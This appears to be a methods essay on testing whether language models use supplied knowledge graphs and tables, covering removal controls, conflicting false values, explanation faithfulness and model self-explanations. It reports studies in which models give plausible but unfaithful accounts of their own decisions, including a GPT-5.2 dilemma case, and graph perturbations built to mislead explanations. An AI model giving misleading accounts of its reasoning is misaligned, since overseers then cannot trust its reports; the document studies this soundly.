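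*TableSeek* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2027) reports a much clearer result. Without a table, Qwen3-30B's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.014 and 0.024, depending on the benchmark's table format. With the right table, it was between 0.717 and 0.748. Stored knowledge alone can't account for the model's performance on this benchmark, although it could still supply individual links. Tian and colleagues did not report the same check for true-or-false statements, because a model's tendency to answer "false" would distort the result.

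Without a table, GPT-4o answered about three quarters of the infobox questions, while Qwen3-30B answered almost none of the TableSeek questions. Both the models and the questions differ, so a tester can't reuse the no-input score from another study.

### Renamed and invented entities

A tester can also replace "Victor Hugo" with an invented name, such as "Ada Renn", throughout the graph and the question. The model can't have learned where Ada Renn was born. If it answers "France" when given the renamed graph, but not after the tester removes the triples about her, it must have got her birthplace from the graph.

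This shows that the model can use such a graph, but not that it did so for Hugo. It might rely on the graph for an unfamiliar person and on stored knowledge for a familiar one.

Changing the name may also fail to hide who the person is. Al McBean's infobox gives his date of birth, the date of his first major-league game and all his teams, so a model could recognise him even under another name. To prevent this, the tester would have to change the identifying details as well, or invent the whole table.

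In experiments by Deng and colleagues, renaming lowered the scores of all six models by 1.6 to 9.1 points when the prompt included worked examples, as one would expect if familiar names help. With the plain prompt, it raised the scores of four models, including PaLM 2's, from 69.75% to 82.10%. Perhaps the unfamiliar names made those models rely more on the table. If so, renaming changed the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

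### Replacing a true value with a false one

The third control makes the graph and the model's stored knowledge point to different answers. For Hugo, the tester could use these triples:

1. (Victor Hugo, born in, Ghent)
2. (Ghent, located in, Belgium)
3. (Victor Hugo, country of birth, Belgium)

If the model answers "Belgium", it followed the edited graph. If it answers "France", it relied on stored knowledge, although it may have processed the triples and treated them as errors. This test has an advantage over deletion because the answer itself identifies its source. But an answer of "Belgium" doesn't prove that the model used the original graph, where either source would have given "France".

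How a model responds also depends on how the false information is presented. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked models questions without any evidence, recorded their answers and then gave them evidence for a different answer. To measure how often a model kept its original answer, they used

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c},$$

where $f_m$ counts answers that match the model's memory and $f_c$ counts answers that match the false evidence.

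When Xie and colleagues only swapped names, as in "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", the models tended to keep their original answers. The models were much more likely to give the false answer when ChatGPT wrote a coherent passage supporting it. When they were given evidence for both answers, they tended to repeat the one they had given from memory.

A tester should therefore change all the triples that bear on the answer. If only triple 3 is changed to "Belgium" while the graph still lists Besançon as Hugo's birthplace, the remaining facts support the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes a conflict between context and memory from a conflict within the context, and changing only triple 3 would create both.

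*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also attributes the different findings to the quality of the evidence. It reports that models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time after name swaps in a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, but followed the fluent passages from Xie and colleagues 96% of the time. The amount of evidence also matters. In another experiment the paper cites, models that received 50 to 100 passages gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

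Newer models can still follow the input when it contradicts correct stored knowledge. The same paper cites work by Sun and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that required stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained plausible conflicting information. A model that repeats a false value from its input may therefore still have the correct value stored.

For tables, Wang and Liu found that models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost on the altered football database. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini lost almost 19 points, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell only from 94.59% to 89.19%, a difference of four questions out of 74. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 88.52% to 68.85% even on questions about a single row, which leave less room for mistakes in reasoning.

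The planned additions are a test with no tables and a check of whether wrong answers match the original database. A version with invented entities would also help, because stored knowledge can raise accuracy on the true values and lower it on the false ones, and the gap between the two combines both effects. Suppose a model scored 90% with true values, 80% with invented entities and 65% with false values. If the three versions were otherwise equally difficult, stored knowledge would have raised accuracy by 10 points when it agreed with the table and lowered it by 15 when it didn't.

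A conflict may also change how the model processes the input. *Memory vs. Context?* describes experiments by Li and others on attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, using a benchmark called ParaConflict. Some heads favoured the remembered answer and others favoured the context, but they could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. If conflict does change the processing, a run with false values may not show what the model does when the values are true.

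The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match the input when the facts change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the models' behavior better than its popularity did. A tester therefore can't assume that models are least likely to adopt false values about famous people, or that results for birthplaces also hold for facts that change, such as a player's current football club.

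### Deleting the triples that support an answer

If a system still answers correctly without the triples that directly support the answer, it may have found another path through the graph or used the model's stored knowledge. If the system also searches documents, it may have found the answer there.

*Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025) reports that the accuracy of its question-answering system, SPLIT-RAG, fell steadily as a larger share of the answer-supporting paths was removed. The system therefore depended on those paths overall, but this result doesn't explain why it still answered some questions correctly. To explain those answers, a tester needs to know how often the same language model is right with no graph.

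*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes that comparison. It deletes critical triples at random, at levels of 20% and 40%, and samples 300 questions for each subset of two benchmarks. Seven methods answer the questions using the same Qwen2.5-7B model, and one of them retrieves nothing. The paper also measures how many of the triples that systems add to repair the graph have no supporting passage in a Wikipedia index. A correct triple with no such passage may well have come from stored knowledge, though it could also be a lucky guess.

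The remaining input can also reveal the answer. *MissDiag* (2026) removes supporting evidence while keeping its rules for additional context fixed, and does not show the language model nodes that have lost all their edges. If "France" stayed on a list of entities after every triple about it was removed, a model that couldn't recall Hugo's country of birth might still recognise the answer there.

For a single question, the tester can use two more runs to check whether the model relied on another path in the graph or on stored knowledge. The first run removes the other path along with the direct triple, and the second removes the whole graph. If the answer stays the same without the direct triple but changes when the other path is also removed, the model was probably using that path. In the Hugo example, the answer would stay "France" in every run.

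In the tests by Terrenzi and colleagues, some of the basic agent's answers stayed correct after the entities it had cited were deleted. The test left out questions that the model could answer without the graph, so the agent probably found another route through the graph rather than using stored knowledge. It may still have used stored knowledge, because a model can fail to recall a fact in one run and recall it in the next, or recall it when something in the remaining graph serves as a hint.

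### Reporting a removal together with its control

A removal result should come with the result for the full input and the result for no input. If $p_{\text{full}}$, $p_{\text{removed}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ are the rates at which the model gives the original answer, two differences are useful:

$$\text{effect} = p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{removed}}, \qquad \text{room} = p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{none}}.$$

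When the room is close to 0, a small effect is uninformative. Dividing the effect by the room to get a single score can be misleading. The same calculation with accuracy for GPT-4o and worked examples gives an effect of 11.80 points and a room of 9.38, so the deleted rows would account for 126% of the table's contribution. This happens because accuracy was lower with the partial table than with no table, which a reader can see only if the report gives all three rates.

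The report should also record the answers themselves, because stored knowledge can be wrong. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 48.7% of one set of questions incorrectly when given no evidence. Suppose a model's stored knowledge wrongly places a less famous writer's birth in Belgium. The model answers "France" when given the full graph, but "Belgium" both after some triples are removed and when given no input. Removing the triples changed the answer, and the no-input run suggests that "Belgium" came from stored knowledge.

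The no-input run should keep the instructions from the other runs where they still make sense. A second version can tell the model to answer from its stored knowledge, since a model that has stored the fact may still refuse under the first version. Asking the question in several wordings also helps, because the answer a model gives from stored knowledge can change with the wording.

Some testers will prefer to drop every question that the model can answer without the input. This leaves more room for removals to change the answers, but the results then apply only to facts missing from the model's stored knowledge. With GPT-4o and the plain prompt, testers would lose about three quarters of the infobox questions. They can keep this information by reporting separate results for the questions the model can and can't answer without the input.

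Here is what such a report might look like, with invented counts of "France" in 100 runs:

| Input | Victor Hugo | Ada Renn |
|---|---|---|
| full graph | 100 | 100 |
| without triple 3 | 100 | 99 |
| without triples 1 and 3 | 100 | 18 |
| no graph | 100 | 2 |

For Ada Renn, we can report that the answer depended on having at least one of triples 1 and 3. The model still answered "France" in 18 runs without them, probably because triple 2 mentions France. For Hugo, we can report only that the model gave the same answer with and without the graph, so we cannot tell from these removals whether it used the triples.

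## Checking whether an explanation is right

A removal test on the Ada Renn graph might indicate that the answer depended on triples 1 and 3, but this result can be wrong. An approximate search can miss sets of triples, and random variation or a gap in the text can make an irrelevant triple look important. Researchers therefore need something to check the explanations against.

### Faithful or merely convincing

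*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Removal tests use only inputs and outputs, so in these tests an explanation is faithful if it names the parts of the graph or table that influenced the output.

Suppose a model ignores delivery times and picks "Arden" from the supplier table because Arden is in the first row. The explanation "Arden is the cheapest supplier that delivers within 10 days" would be plausible but unfaithful. "Arden is in the first row" would be faithful, though many readers would think it was a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Such an explanation gives readers no reason to look further.

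No one can directly observe what influenced a model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) states that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the available substitutes rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

A check should at least be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this and cites the example of a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a model's trained weights with random ones. If an explanation method gives the same output with both sets of weights, it can't be explaining anything the model learned.

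### How XGRAG scores and checks its explanations

Li and colleagues criticised KGRAG-Ex for having no dedicated evaluation of its explanations, and they built one into their own method, XGRAG. XGRAG scores each node or edge $p$ by how little the answer without it resembles the original one. It then divides each score, $\mathrm{Imp}(p)$, by the largest:

$$\mathrm{Imp}_{\text{norm}}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{Imp}(p)}{\max_{p'} \mathrm{Imp}(p')}.$$

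It calls a part important if the result is above 0.5.

To check an explanation, Li and colleagues compare the important parts with the parts they label as relevant in a separate calculation. They label a part as relevant if its own embedding has a similarity above 0.5 to the model's original answer.

Dividing by the largest score gives at least one part a 1, however small the raw scores are. If no removal changed the answer, the formula divides by zero. Suppose three removals only reword the answer slightly and score 0.02, 0.015 and 0.005. The normalised scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, so XGRAG calls two parts important. In another graph the scores might be 0.90, 0.40 and 0.02. The second part normalises to 0.44 and counts as unimportant, although removing it changed the answer 20 times as much as the most influential removal in the first graph. Reporting the raw scores as well would avoid this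 problem.

Li and colleagues tried to reduce rewording by setting the temperature to 0 and telling the model to keep its opening sentence the same. They also gave the model only the graph, whereas LightRAG, the retrieval system that XGRAG uses, normally supplies text passages too. Leaving out the passages isolates the graph's effect, but the answer being explained may differ from the one an ordinary LightRAG user would get.

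The comparison was with RAG-Ex, which removes words or sentences from retrieved text. Li and colleagues report these averages over all their stories and question types:

| Method | Part removed | F1 | MRR | P@10% | P@30% | P@50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex | word | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| RAG-Ex | sentence | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| XGRAG | node | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
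| XGRAG | edge | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

F1 combines precision and recall for the important parts. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the rank the method gives the most relevant part. P@10% is the overlap between the top 10% of the method's ranking and the top 10% by relevance, and the other two columns measure the same overlap for larger percentages.

The reported 14.81% improvement is the relative difference in F1 between nodes (0.62) and words (0.54). In the table, edges score below sentences on P@10% and P@50% and tie with them on P@30%, although Li and colleagues write that their method scores higher on every measure at both levels.

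A random ranking would score roughly 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 on the last three columns. Nodes do far better than that in the top tenth, but both nodes and edges are close to chance in the top half. The word-based baseline scores 0.19 in the top half, which is oddly much worse than chance. Perhaps the influential words tended not to resemble the answer, or repeated words affected the calculation.

The other two columns, MRR and F1, are hard to compare across methods. The expected MRR of a random ranking is about 0.17 for 21 nodes and about 0.02 for 300 words. Li and colleagues note that short lists inflate this measure. F1 depends on how many parts have a positive label. If 45% of the nodes had one, a method that called every node important would also score 0.62.

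### Resemblance is not influence

The labels are the bigger problem. Suppose a version of the Ada Renn graph leaves out the direct triple and adds two irrelevant ones, and the model needs the first two triples to answer "France".

| Triple | Resembles the answer "France" | Influences the answer |
|---|---|---|
| (Ada Renn, born in, Lyon) | no | yes |
| (Lyon, located in, France) | yes | yes |
| (France, capital, Paris) | yes | no |
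| (France, borders, Spain) | yes | no |

A correct explanation names the first two triples. Only one of them is labelled relevant, so its precision is 1/2. It includes one of the three triples labelled relevant, so its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.4. A program that searches for the word "France" would get an F1 of 1 without removing anything. An embedding might capture some similarity between Lyon and France, but that would only reduce the problem.

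The labels also depend only on the graph and the answer. If two models answered "France" for different reasons, they would get the same labels, so a correct explanation of at least one model's answer would look wrong.

Li and colleagues give a real case in which a node influenced the answer without resembling it, though they present the case as a success. The model was asked what material the gift that Della buys for Jim in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi" is made of, and it answered "Gold watch". Removing the node for Della changed the answer most, followed by removing the node for the gold watch. They considered the gold watch the most relevant node, so XGRAG would score lower on a ranking measure for putting Della first. But it makes sense that the answer to a question about Della depends on her node.

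The answer is also wrong. In the story, Della buys a platinum chain for a gold watch that Jim already owns. Labels based on the model's answer therefore mark the parts that resemble its mistake. They could help explain the mistake, but Li and colleagues say they approximate human intuition about relevance, and a person looking for relevant evidence would want the parts about the chain.

The merging results also suggest that F1 is not a good guide to the quality of an explanation. Li and colleagues tried different similarity thresholds for merging entities in the story of Goldilocks. F1 was about 0.83 at thresholds from 0 to 0.3, fell as low as 0.69 at intermediate thresholds, and rose to 0.79 at higher ones. At a threshold of 0, nearly all entities of the same type would merge, so Goldilocks and the bears could become one node. A reader could hardly tell from the resulting explanation which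 character mattered, yet its F1 would be among the highest. Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 because it gave better rankings, which seems sensible.

### One story and a filtered correlation

The main comparison covers 13 documents, but several other tests use only the Goldilocks story, for which the paper lists five sample questions. These include comparisons of question types, of five language models, and of node removal with edge removal, and a test of whether merging helps. Merging raised F1 on this story from 0.41 to 0.71 and MRR from 0.66 to 1.00, but a perfect score on so few questions is not very impressive.

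The five models had F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.71, which Li and colleagues describe as robust. Each model also built its own graph, so part of the spread in scores may come from differences between the graphs.

The correlation with centrality has a different flaw. Li and colleagues kept only the correlations with a p-value below 0.05 and then sorted them into weak (up to 0.4), moderate and strong (at least 0.6). In a graph with 21 nodes, like the one for Della's gift, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be significant, so the filter removes every weak one. With 10 nodes the threshold is about 0.63, so only strong correlations can remain. They also sorted by absolute value, so a strong negative correlation would count as strong. A fairer report would also include the correlations that weren't significant.

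Li and colleagues acknowledge that using semantic similarity to measure faithfulness may introduce biases, and that they tested only locally run models and English narratives. They propose using stronger language models as judges, or relevance scores from human annotators. These would probably give better relevance labels, but a person or model judging relevance still doesn't know what influenced the answer, so the check would still measure plausibility.

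### RAG-Ex against users' expectations

RAG-Ex's developers had already compared its explanations with human annotations, for which users marked the parts of the input that they believed were significant. *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* reports an F1 of 76.9% for this comparison. In the tests by Li and colleagues, RAG-Ex scored only 0.34 with sentences and 0.54 with words. The scores are not directly comparable because the data and models differ, but the choice of reference may account for much of the gap.

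A high score for matching users' expectations doesn't always mean that an explanation is right. RAG-Ex found that models answered better when the explanations matched what users expected. This suggests that some poor matches came from cases where the model relied on the wrong part of the input. A faithful explanation of such a case should differ from what users expect.

RAG-Ex also asked users to rate explanations. Its own scored 3.42 for completeness and 3.45 for correctness, compared with 3.98 and 4.04 for those from a method that uses the model's internals. Users can't see what influenced the model, so the correctness scores measure how correct an explanation seems. RAG-Ex acknowledges that its explanations are approximate and don't necessarily show how the model works.

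According to *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), RAG-Ex chose deletion after comparing six kinds of edit, including synonyms, antonyms, random noise and changes of order. Leaving out one token at a time identified the critical tokens best.

### Corrupted graphs that kept their accuracy

A graph path can look like the reason for a model's output even when the model doesn't rely on it. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, using systems that combined BERT, an early language model, with a separate neural encoder for the graph. They trained each system on the original graph, froze the system's weights, altered the whole graph and measured accuracy again.

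These are the accuracies, in percent, for one system, MHGRN, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The graph was ConceptNet, which stores commonsense facts.

| Graph used in the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| original | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| relations swapped between edges | 53.42 | 67.30 |
| relations replaced with implausible ones | 52.22 | 67.60 |
| edges redirected to other entities | 52.22 | 67.00 |
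| all but 10 edges deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 |
| relations replaced by a trained program | 55.52 | 67.70 |
| graph's vector set to zero | 53.99 | 66.40 |
| separate model without a graph | 53.41 | 62.00 |

On OpenBookQA, almost none of the changes that Raman and colleagues made to the graph had much effect. The system scored 67.60% with ten edges left and 68.00% with all of them. It beat the model without a graph by 6 points, and it kept 4.4 of those points even when the graph's vector was set to zero. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from training with the graph rather than from using it during the test.

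The results on CommonsenseQA are different, and I think the paper's general conclusion understates this. The simple alterations reduced accuracy to about that of the model without a graph, so the system did depend on the graph's content. Only the trained program preserved much of the graph's benefit, and Raman and colleagues had trained it to make facts implausible while keeping the system accurate. Its success shows that such misleading graphs exist, but not that the system ignored graphs in general.

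They also showed people the paths to which MHGRN gave the most attention on questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths from the original graph scored 0.081 for relevance on CommonsenseQA and 0.111 on OpenBookQA, while those from the altered graph scored 0.115 and 0.100. The raters agreed only slightly with each other, but they clearly didn't find either kind of path very useful.

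One question was about a man who wanted his cards to be more personal and chose not to print them. In the original graph, the path was "print is an antonym of handwritten", which looks like a good reason to answer "handwritten". In the altered graph, the path was "print does not desire handwritten", which is nonsense. If a system gives the right answer with both graphs, it may be using the link between the two words regardless of the relation.

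Removing an edge does not show whether the system relied on the relation or only on the link between the two entities. The answer could change in either case, and the explanation would show the same readable triple. To find out whether the relation matters, a tester can keep both entities and replace only the relation's label with a false one. If the answer stays the same with the false label but changes when the tester removes the whole edge, the triple influenced the answer, but probably not through its meaning.

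### Do language models reading text behave the same way?

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, ran a related experiment on models that read the graph as text. The experiment used 125 questions about Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Each question came with 50 triples, including the path that a database query identified as leading to the answer.

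Canedo first replaced the triples that were not on the path with triples from another question. Even replacing all of them changed the average F1 of four models' answers by only +0.003 (95% interval −0.019 to +0.031). The path made up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so this replaced about half the graph. When Canedo replaced the whole graph, path included, F1 across six models fell from 0.579 to 0.005.

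That prompt told the models to use only the provided facts. With a prompt that also allowed their own knowledge, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. With this second prompt, F1 was 0.551 on questions that the models could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest.

These models therefore depended heavily on the graph's content, unlike MHGRN on OpenBookQA. The task may explain part of the difference, because commonsense questions often don't need a graph. An older test of *Fact Finder* (2024), a medical question-answering system, also suggests that models depend on the content they are given. When researchers deliberately supplied results from the wrong database queries, GPT-4o declined to answer in 65 of 69 cases and GPT-4 Turbo in 63.

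Neither experiment fully repeats the one by Raman and colleagues, because neither kept the entities and corrupted the relations between them. A language model's answers might depend on whether the graph is about the right topic, but very little on whether the relation between Lyon and a French region is labelled "located in" or "twinned with". The kidney example from KGRAG-Ex, where blanking a relation changed the answer, is some evidence that labels can matter, but it covers only one question.

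Canedo also reports faithfulness, the share of the triples a model cites that appear in its input. It fell from 0.914 to 0.888 as irrelevant triples replaced relevant ones. Faithfulness can detect invented citations, but not citations of real triples that had no effect on the answer.

### Better references

**Planted causes.** A tester can build an input in which the cause of the answer is known. For example, a graph could contain 30 irrelevant triples and one that gives Ada Renn's country of birth. A good explanation should rank that triple first. The tester has to run the model on the graph without that triple to confirm that the answer depends on it.

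An exhaustive test of single removals will pass this check almost automatically, because it performs the same comparison. The check is more useful for methods that skip most removals, such as surrogates and trained masks. Planting two routes to the answer makes the check harder and more informative. A method should then find both, which leave-one-out scores can't do.

Researchers have also used planted causes to test models' own explanations. They add a hidden cue that pushes the model towards one answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026) point out that newer models follow such cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to judge. This matters less for removal tests, because the planted fact can be ordinary information that the model should use.

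**Predicting new edits.** A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measure this by having a second model make predictions with and without the explanation. If the two accuracies are $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$, the normalised gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

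It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it doesn't help and negative if it misleads.

The original Ada Renn graph had eight subsets of triples, and the model answered "France" for five of them. Without an explanation, someone who always predicted "France" would be right 5 times out of 8. Suppose the explanation is that the answer depends on triple 3, which gives the country directly. Predictions based on it are wrong only when triples 1 and 2 are present without triple 3, so they are right 7 times out of 8. The gain is $(7/8 - 5/8)/(3/8)$, or about 0.67. An explanation that also includes the route through triples 1 and 2 has a gain of 1.

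This check needs no human opinions or labels, and it penalises incomplete explanations. The edits must be new, because otherwise a method could succeed by repeating results it already had. ContextCite, for example, tests its surrogate on removals that weren't used to fit it.

**Random removals of equal size.** An explanation can also be checked by removing the parts named in it and comparing the effect with that of removing the same amount at random. Terrenzi and colleagues did this with entities that agents had cited, and Canedo's replacement of irrelevant triples follows the same logic. The amount should be measured in tokens where possible, since one well-connected node can carry as much text as ten others. The comparison needs new runs, as does any retest of parts that looked promising.

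This check can give the wrong result when facts are redundant. Shapley values correctly rank triple 3 first in the Ada Renn graph, but removing triple 3 alone has no effect, so the ranking would look no better than a random one. An incomplete explanation can also pass, such as one that names only one of two separate facts that each affect the answer.

User studies measure plausibility when they ask whether an explanation seems correct. They come closer to testing faithfulness when they ask users to predict the system's answer, as the study of Plan-of-SQLs did, although users may partly rely on working out the right answer themselves. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people understand an explanation, which removing parts of a graph or table cannot show.

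### Can the model explain itself?

A model's own account of why it gave an answer may be convincing without being faithful, although asking for it takes only one call and removals can take hundreds. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* suggests that training on human feedback could work against faithful explanations, and notes that most evaluations of models' self-explanations have focused on plausibility.

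One form of self-explanation closely matches a removal test. A tester asks the model how the input would have to change for its answer to change, then runs the changed input to see whether the answer changes. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets this way. In one maths problem, a Llama model correctly gave the weight of a package as 16 pounds. When they asked it to revise the problem so that its answer became 25, it wrote a problem whose correct answer was 22, and then answered that problem with 26.

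Success rates varied widely between tasks and were in single digits on maths for most models. They also differed a lot when the original answer and the request stayed in the conversation, so the changed input should go to the model in a new conversation, as in a removal test.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also checked whether the proposed changes were as small as possible. They used three simple tables, on income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four columns each. Each table contained every combination of values, which came to between 1,600 and 1,936 rows. They ran each of seven models on every row to find the smallest change that would alter its prediction.

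When simply asked for a change, the models usually proposed one that worked, but it was the smallest possible only 2.89% of the time on average. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, often by making a drastic change. To turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it picked the largest house in the table, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Learning that the model would classify this house as expensive is not informative.

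When asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models usually proposed one that was too small to do so. On the income table, the share of proposed changes that altered the prediction fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any table.

Random variation doesn't explain these failures. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one Llama model, and 91.4% of the changes that had originally failed did so with every wording. Poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failures either, since o3 always identified the closest of four rows in a separate test. The researchers found no attempt in DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning to predict the model's own behaviour, and telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

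A year later, Mayne, Kang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with newer models. They tested 18 of them on seven tabular datasets, including heart disease and income. Each model classified a row and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how the first model would classify a second row that differed in at most two features. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested, with normalised gains between 11.0% and 36.5%.

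Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced a model's explanations with ones from models in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations had gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

A model's own explanations do seem to help more than another model's, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. Across the five families, another model's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of a model's own. Most of what the explanations convey could therefore be general knowledge about the task that any good model would mention, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease.

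Between about 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill either four men or four women. GPT-5.2 let the car continue into the men and gave as its reason a preference for not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue into the women.

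The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible because the two tests require different information. An explanation that mentions high blood pressure helps a reader predict that the model will judge a patient with normal pressure differently, even if it doesn't give the pressure at which the model's judgment would change. The 2026 tests had also already grouped such numbers into ranges. Finding the smallest change that would alter the judgment requires knowing that threshold. Newer models may also be better at finding it than the ones in the 2025 tests.

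Both studies changed values instead of deleting parts, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model can name its own counterfactual sets. They do suggest that the tester can ask the model which triples or cells it relied on and try removing those first, just as RAGE starts with the documents that have the highest relevance scores. If the model's account is wrong, the search takes longer, but the tester still reports only removals that changed the answer.
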